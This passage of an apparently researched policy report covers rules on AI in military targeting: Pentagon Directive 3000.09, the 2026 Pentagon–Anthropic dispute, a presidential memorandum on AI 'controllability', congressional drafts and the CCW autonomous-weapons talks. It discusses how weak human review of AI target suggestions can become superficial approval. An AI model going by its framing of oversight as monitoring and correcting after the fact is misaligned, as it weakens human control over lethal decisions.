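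CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that connects sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right. That would close the gap, but a narrower rule for software that nominates people or buildings for attack would address most of the danger with much less paperwork.

AI agents widen the gap. Tan notes that it is unclear how the directive would classify an agent that plans and carries out several steps of an operation. An agent might collect the evidence on a warehouse, choose a missile and draft the order, leaving an officer to press one button. If pressing that button counts as selecting the target, the directive requires no more of this arrangement than of a guided missile.

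### The January 2026 strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" fighting force. One of its lead projects, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for battle management. The strategy also aims to give the armed forces the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves very little time to learn how often a new model omits evidence about civilians from a target summary.

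The strategy also changed the terms for suppliers. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that Hegseth told the department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had stricter terms. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI. Anthropic accepted most military work but ruled out mass surveillance of people in the United States and fully autonomous weapons.

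The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop both limits, and Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the day before the deadline. He said that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that AI could assemble scattered, legally available data into a picture of anyone's life.

On the 27th President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon up to six months to replace them. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage or spy on military systems. The Pentagon formally applied the label in early March. The war with Iran began the morning after Trump's order, while Claude was still running in Maven.

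OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of the deadline. Google and SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, later agreed to supply models for such networks too. OpenAI's published terms allow all lawful purposes but bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". OpenAI said this clause held the Pentagon to the policies then in force, even if they later changed. But the policy in force was the 2023 directive, which lets officials approve weapons that attack without further human action, so the clause may rule out very little. OpenAI also said it would run its models only in the cloud and not on devices such as drones. This probably restricts their use in weapons more than the clause does, because it would make them hard to use in a weapon that has lost its radio link.

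Anthropic sued on 9 March. It filed in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, suspended Trump's order and one version of the label, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other version. Both rulings were interim and did not finally decide whether the government's actions were lawful.

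### Who should set the limits

The government's first argument is that voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a weapon, but neither can replace a company's board. If every supplier wrote its own rules, an officer who used five programs in a day would have to follow five sets of company rules, and might have to ask a company in the middle of an operation whether a use counted as "mass" surveillance. Unlawful attacks are already forbidden, even without company rules. The Pentagon also said that it had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic ruled out, but objected to a contractor having a veto. A supplier's refusals can do harm when its product is deeply embedded in classified systems.

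Anthropic's case is partly about reliability. A model's developers usually know more than its buyers about how it fails, and a use can be lawful long before it is safe. A manufacturer that believed its brakes would fail on a heavy truck could refuse to sell them for one, even if the law let the customer fit them. The case is also about conscience. Selling the government one service does not oblige a company to help with everything the government may lawfully do, and most of the law on buying and analysing personal data was written before software could analyse data on a whole population.

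These positions conflict less than they appear to. An elected government can decide what its forces do, and a company can decline to help. The Pentagon could have let the contract end and bought from a competitor. The supply-chain label is harder to justify on democratic grounds because it also affects the company's business with other military contractors. The Pentagon's best argument for the label is that a contractor's product might depend on a model whose maker could restrict its use in wartime. That is a reasonable worry about Maven, but a planned replacement would also address it.

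Neither of Anthropic's limits applied to Claude's known work in Maven, where people still approved the targets. Even if Anthropic had won the argument completely in February, its terms would have allowed the use of its model in planning the strikes on Iran.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews of the text. The update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". The memorandum never mentions human judgement, and it refers to human oversight only once, to criticise competitors for neglecting it. It requires AI to be reliable and "controllable", meaning that someone can monitor a system and correct it. A commander could meet that definition by monitoring a thousand strikes and correcting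 the software afterwards.

The deadline passed on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, although it may have issued one privately. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about an update, because the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons. His argument is more reassuring about a drone that might crash than about a target list that contains a school, because a commander may never find out that the list was wrong.

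The memorandum also bars companies from being able to block, degrade or materially change, without the government's approval, an AI system that US forces depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, takes this to mean companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products, but the wording is less clear than that. A remote off switch would plainly give a company the ability to block use, and training a model to refuse certain orders probably would too. A contractual limit does not by itself block use, so a company could argue that it may still negotiate one.

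Hegseth has reorganised the forces that would use such weapons. On 30 September he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring military drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo two months later set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

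### What Congress has proposed

The directive is only policy, so a defence secretary can change it without asking Congress. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to put much of it into law through its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. Liang reports that the text closely follows a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

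The draft would keep the senior review and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and would specify some of what that phrase requires. People would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. No AI could decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though the draft leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate proposal to ban using AI to choose nuclear targets.

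Two provisions could matter a good deal for decision support. According to NOTUS, the draft would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless the process included appropriate levels of human judgement. This would extend the standard beyond weapons to planning, but NOTUS notes that the bill does not explain what that judgement would look like. Systems covered by the bill would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Such records could show whether AI helped to choose a target, something Central Command could not establish for the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

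The draft gives an important part of its enforcement to the Pentagon's office for operational testing, whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two thirds.

The House committee's shorter version would require the Pentagon to update its own policy with many of the same issues in mind, but leave the details to the department. A later text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was dated 8 December and only then ready for introduction. The Senate committee's rules were therefore not yet law, and they can become law only if the version that both chambers pass includes them.

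The previous year's defence act is already in force, but it deals mainly with institutions and purchasing. The Institute for Law & AI singles out the act's requirements for a committee of senior officials to set policy on advanced AI and for a standard way to assess the models the Pentagon uses. The Pentagon could use that assessment to measure the share of errors that reviewers catch.

### Britain and China

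Britain's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, similarly requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The term "context-appropriate" leaves the commander with the same questions as "appropriate" in the American phrase. The policy also says that Britain does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons, and that political leaders will always keep human control of its nuclear weapons.

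The bigger difference is that JSP 936, the rules the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024, covers AI throughout the ministry's work and not only in weapons. The rules therefore apply to a program that ranks targets for the Digital Targeting Web, even if it is not considered a weapon system. But they are the ministry's own rules, and a future government could loosen them without passing a law.

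China's stated position sounds stricter than either. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China said that weapon systems must remain under human control and that people should be able to suspend them at any time. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden, then US president, agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But China has not published an equivalent of Directive 3000.09 specifying which officers must approve which systems, or what they must check. Its commitment to human control is therefore harder to test than the American one, and a program that only recommends targets could satisfy it as long as somebody could turn it off.

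## International talks on autonomous weapons and military AI

A government can loosen its own rules on military AI, and those rules do not restrain its enemies. Since 2013 states have therefore discussed shared rules for autonomous weapons, mostly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In November 2026 they decided to draft an agreement by 2028, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The agreement will probably not cover most decision-support systems, because the talks are about weapons that attack without a person's approval.

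### How the CCW works

The CCW dates from 1980 and has five protocols, each on one kind of weapon or hazard, such as incendiary weapons. In 1995 its parties banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had adopted them. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite this as a precedent. But the parties have adopted no new law regulating weapons for 30 years, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. The CCW's 2003 protocol deals only with clearing up explosives after a war.

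The 128 parties decide by consensus, so one state can block a treaty that the other 127 want. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) points out that any deal is therefore likely to be limited to modest terms that every party can accept.

A single state can also delay the talks over procedure. In November 2024, Russia refused to confirm the rules for the annual meeting unless the other parties restricted the role of observers, which include the ICRC and campaign groups. The parties met informally instead (Varella, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, 2024). Observer rights caused another dispute on the first day of the November 2026 conference, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

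The consensus rule helps keep the major military powers in the talks. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong to the CCW, and a protocol they accepted would cover many of the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons. But consensus also gives each state a veto, which it can use to stop the others from making rules for themselves through the CCW. A state does not need the veto to avoid those rules, because each party chooses which protocols to join.

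### What the draft text contains

The parties agreed in 2013 to hold informal meetings of experts, and held them in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal expert group followed. In 2019 states agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that the law of war applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions about using them. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* notes that states had still not fully agreed on what an autonomous weapon is.

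In 2023 the parties asked the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (reproduced in United Nations, 2025), without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed a draft called the rolling text, and delegations worked on it until September 2026.

The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still meets this definition if an operator sets the parameters of its targets beforehand, for example any tank in a certain valley.

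The draft would prohibit weapons that nobody can use lawfully, such as inherently indiscriminate ones. It would also prohibit any use whose effects the attacker cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Armies could use other autonomous weapons under conditions. The main condition begins "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed", and its purpose is to make the weapons' use and effects comply with international law. The draft lists measures that states should take to achieve this:

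- limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without a person's intervention
- make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can deactivate or destroy itself
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects

Other provisions cover testing, training, biased data and automation bias.

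The prohibitions would change little, because the law already forbids the attacks they describe. The measures could change more. A commander who sends drones against vehicles on one road for 20 minutes, with a maximum of five attacks, knows roughly what they might hit, unlike one who sends them against enemy vehicles anywhere in a province until further notice. But the measures are worded only as things states *should* do, so a government could accept the text and skip most of them.

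In August 2026 the UN and the ICRC jointly called for a treaty that would go further. Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that they wanted to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects the operator cannot predict and those that target people. The December draft does not ban the second kind, although a state that followed its advice on military objects would not aim autonomous weapons at people. In a working paper that month, the ICRC (2026) accepted that the latest draft fulfilled the group's mandate, but listed critical elements that a binding treaty would still need.

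#### The last week of drafting

The expert group adopted its final report in September 2026, after changes that "significantly watered down" the text, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Delegates discussed the report at a preparatory meeting the following week, and the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* provides an automatic transcript. Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. France's delegate listed subjects that still needed work, including legal reviews of modified weapons, testing, accountability in practice and limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters.

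The December draft had covered all of these. The limit on mission parameters seems to have stayed in the text until almost the end. On 4 September, the day the group adopted the report, Turkey's delegate was still explaining how Turkey understood a paragraph about such parameters, according to another United Nations transcript.

The main phrase also changed, from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". According to a UN transcript, Greece's delegate preferred the original order but accepted the new one because the text made clear that people exercise the control. Without that clarification, a government could have argued that software may supply the control. Italy's delegate said people could exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". Indirect control might include choices developers made months before launch, which would allow a weapon that nobody supervises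 during an attack.

Turkey's delegate said that the phrase set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. Austria accepted the same phrase but insisted that humans must always remain in control. The group probably reached consensus on this point by choosing words that the two governments could interpret differently.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

At the CCW's Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, the parties then had to decide whether to turn the group's elements into a treaty. On 22 October, 50 states had called for a strict negotiating mandate. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026) describes an Irish-led plan for 25 days of negotiations in 2027, after which an expert group would submit a draft protocol.

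Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push to negotiate a treaty within a year. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that early in the week a clear majority supported a proposal to finish a binding protocol by 2028. The United States proposed spending five years discussing optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

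Løvold gives the most detailed account of how the wording changed. It comes from a newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group that criticised the outcome, and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
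| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. By then the treaty's supporters had given up their main demand, a binding result, which the 2:00 version no longer required. Delegates adopted the final wording shortly before 5:00.

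#### What the mandate commits states to

According to Jurist's summary of the conference's draft final document, the expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The parties have therefore committed to meet and try to write an instrument, but they have not promised to prohibit any weapon, make the instrument binding or adopt it, and any party can still block it.

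Much of the criticism concerned the loss of the word "negotiate", and there is some reason for pessimism about its replacement. The group's 2021 mandate was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022), and it did not lead to a treaty. But a mandate to elaborate can lead to one. In 2019, on Russia's initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee to elaborate a convention on cybercrime, which it adopted in 2024. The important difference is that the cybercrime committee had to produce a convention, while the CCW group has to produce "an instrument", which could be a list of good practices.

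The talks have advanced slightly, judging by what the group has to produce. In 2021 it had to produce possible measures, in 2023 elements of an instrument, and now an instrument. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward" (statement reproduced in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). That seems generous for five years' work, although a complete draft would at least give states something definite to accept or reject.

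### The arguments over a treaty

Treaty supporters offer moral, practical and legal reasons. Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, told NPR that letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions crosses a moral line, however good the technology is. This is a form of the dignity argument. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, warned that criminals and armed groups could easily buy or build autonomous weapons. A treaty could restrict factories and exports, but it would do less to stop a group from fitting a commercial computer to a cheap drone.

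Austria's delegate said at the September meeting that separate national approaches and interpretations could undermine international law. This is probably the best argument for a treaty. Existing law does not clearly settle how much of an attack a person must judge, and a court may never settle this, because militaries rarely let outsiders see how they chose a target.

Russia's delegate replied that existing law applies in full, and that nobody had made a convincing case for new restrictions. Russia also argues that autonomous weapons can reduce harm and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The US government likewise prefers to leave controls to individual states. Its delegate said in September that the group needed more time, over several years, to work out how existing rules apply and when states should review modified weapons. India's delegate wanted any rules to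 reflect states' different security situations and to avoid stigmatising new technology.

The claim that existing law is enough is a strong objection to the draft's prohibitions, which mostly restate that law. It is a weaker objection to the provisions on human judgement, because lawyers who accept the same treaties disagree about what they require.

Opponents would also lose little by making the draft binding if it only repeated existing duties, but Turkey's statement helps explain why they might still object. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I (1977), the main treaty on attacks, and its delegate insisted that words such as "must" in the group's report apply to each state only as far as its existing obligations go. A CCW protocol could put the duties in the draft in writing for countries outside that treaty, including the United States.

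Another objection is that states cannot regulate a weapon they have not defined. The group weakened this objection in September by agreeing on a definition, which the US delegate praised as something that had "long eluded us". The technology will keep changing, and In den Bosch still called the definition a working characterisation. But a rule that someone must know where and for how long a weapon will operate depends little on what kind of software steers it.

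### Ways around the veto

Counts of the treaty's supporters depend on how support is defined. By August 2026 more than 70 states, including 66 parties to the CCW, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. Midway through the November conference, the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one.

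#### Article 8 of the CCW

Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties can call a conference to negotiate a new protocol. Stop Killer Robots puts that majority at 65, and 66 parties had said they were ready. In September, Panama's delegate suggested exploring this route. However, Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same way as the convention, which states adopted by consensus. A majority could therefore start negotiations, but one state might still be able to block the result.

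#### The General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no state has a veto there. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, states held consultations in New York in 2025 under the next resolution, 79/62, and In den Bosch explained the CCW group's "carefully crafted" mandate there.

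Later in 2025, the UN General Assembly asked the CCW's parties, in resolution 80/57, to work towards completing the draft elements "with a view to future negotiations". The Assembly's disarmament committee had approved the resolution with 156 votes in favour, while the United States and Russia voted against. Stop Killer Robots (2025) called the resolution modest because it did not start negotiations. A government that wanted only more talks in Geneva could therefore easily have voted yes, so the 156 votes are weak evidence of how many states would join a treaty.

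Besides encouraging the CCW, the Assembly could adopt a treaty itself. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports. Its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it by vote within days. States could try the same with autonomous weapons if the CCW group produces a good draft in 2028 and one or two parties reject it.

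#### A separate treaty

Willing states could also negotiate a treaty without the others. After the CCW's parties failed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1996, Canada invited governments that wanted a ban to negotiate a separate treaty, and they finished it the next year. Norway began a similar process that led to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* cites both treaties when arguing that states should not accept an agreement that leaves some autonomous weapons unregulated.

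The United States, Russia, China and India joined neither the treaty banning anti-personnel mines nor the one banning cluster munitions. Even so, trade in anti-personnel mines fell sharply, including among states outside the ban. The treaties did less to restrain countries that felt seriously threatened. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and in 2025 five European countries near Russia moved to leave the landmine treaty.

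A ban on autonomous weapons would also be harder to check than a ban on mines. An inspector can recognise a mine by looking at it, but two drones that look identical may differ only in whether their software requires a pilot's approval to attack. An army could install the autonomous version after the inspector leaves.

South Africa wants a negotiating mandate, but its delegate warned in September against moving the subject out of the CCW, as did the delegates of Russia and South Korea. They worry that competing forums would produce competing rules. After the November conference, Løvold concluded that serious states would have to go elsewhere. A treaty among 80 or 100 countries could affect states outside it if its members refused to buy drones without the required controls. That would give manufacturers in the United States or Turkey a reason to build those controls in, though it would not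 change what Russia builds for itself.

### Why decision support falls outside the talks

The CCW's draft mostly does not cover Maven, Delta and Lavender, because a person is supposed to approve each target before an attack. The draft counts each approval as human intervention, even if an officer accepts forty suggested buildings an hour.

In den Bosch, the chair, narrowed this gap slightly by explaining that the September definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A drone that can attack with or without a pilot's approval would therefore count. By the same reasoning, the definition might also cover a platform connected directly to guns if its software had a setting that automatically approved any target scored above 90%. Removing that setting would take the platform outside the definition, even if the officers using it still approved every such target.

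In den Bosch also recorded that, much as in the Pentagon's directive, a weapon is not autonomous if it attacks only a "specific group of targets" that people have chosen themselves. But a person can "choose" a group by accepting a program's suggestion.

A treaty with this definition could encourage superficial approval. Suppose a new protocol required tests, limits on the area of operation and a legal review after each major change for a drone that finds and attacks vehicles by itself. The manufacturer could avoid these duties by making the drone wait for an operator's click before attacking. That would be an improvement if the operator could see the vehicle clearly and had time to think, but it would achieve very little if the operator saw only a labelled square for two seconds.

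Davidovic's warning that AI agents can leave people with little to judge also applies to weapons that the draft does cover. For example, a commander might limit a drone swarm to one valley because an AI agent reported no civilians there. A human decides on the limit, but whether it protects civilians depends on a decision-support system that the draft does not regulate.

Some of the draft's provisions would suit decision support well, particularly those on automation bias, understandable displays and training. States could extend them to any software that nominates people or buildings for attack. But the expert group's mandate concerns lethal autonomous weapons, and governments that resist rules for these weapons are unlikely to accept a broader mandate.

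### Agreements that do cover decision support

#### The Political Declaration

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, including Britain, France and Germany, but Russia and China have not. The declaration counts decision-support systems as military AI. Endorsing states agree that senior officials should oversee the most consequential uses, that staff should be able to audit how developers built a system, and that the military should test it throughout its life. They also agree to train people who use these systems, or approve their use, to understand the systems' limits and avoid automation bias.

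These commitments address the right problems, but each government decides for itself whether it has met them. The declaration is not legally binding, provides no inspectors, and does not require endorsing states to publish results. The promised training should prevent the kind of over-reliance on Maven that reportedly preceded the strike on the school in Minab. But the declaration gives no other endorsing state the right to see the US investigation or to ask what training the officers involved had received.

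#### The REAIM summits

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) cover much more than weapons. Support for their closing texts has fallen, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

| Summit | Text | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to action | China endorsed it |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 states, including the United States but not China |
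| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of the 85 participating states |

CIGI dates the third text to 2025, but the summit took place in February 2026. Neither the United States nor China signed.

The texts call for human responsibility and human judgement in the use of military AI, and the third was meant to put the earlier ideas into practice. The US government had changed since Seoul, and the new administration was much less willing to accept international rules on AI. The more specific promises may also have discouraged governments, but the fall in the number of states supporting the texts is not enough to establish which part of the text, if any, led them to withhold support.

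Like the Political Declaration, the REAIM texts are voluntary and provide for no outside checks. Officials can still cite them to argue for better training or testing at home. A government that has publicly promised to preserve human judgement may find it slightly harder to defend a system that leaves its officers 20 seconds per target.

#### UN resolutions on military AI

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in the military domain by 159 votes to two, with Russia and North Korea against. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. That focus brought decision support into a UN process, and the ICRC used its 2025 submission to explain what the law requires of people who rely on such software. In a second resolution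 in 2025, the Assembly arranged informal exchanges in Geneva for 2026.

This process includes far more countries than REAIM, but so far it has required very little of them. A state can vote for both resolutions without changing how it uses its targeting software.

#### What outsiders could check

Governments could publish each year how many targets their software proposed, what share reviewers rejected, and what share of deliberately planted errors the reviewers caught. These figures would not disclose any target or algorithm. Inspecting the software instead would reveal secrets and might not show whether people use it carefully, which is the main question.

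The rejection rate would be hard to interpret on its own. Reviewers who accept 9,990 of 10,000 proposals may be skilled officers using excellent software, or they may be approving proposals without proper scrutiny. The share of planted errors they caught would help to distinguish the two. A government could falsify its figures, and outsiders could not easily prove it. But leaked records or testimony from former staff could contradict a specific figure more easily than a promise of "appropriate" human judgement.
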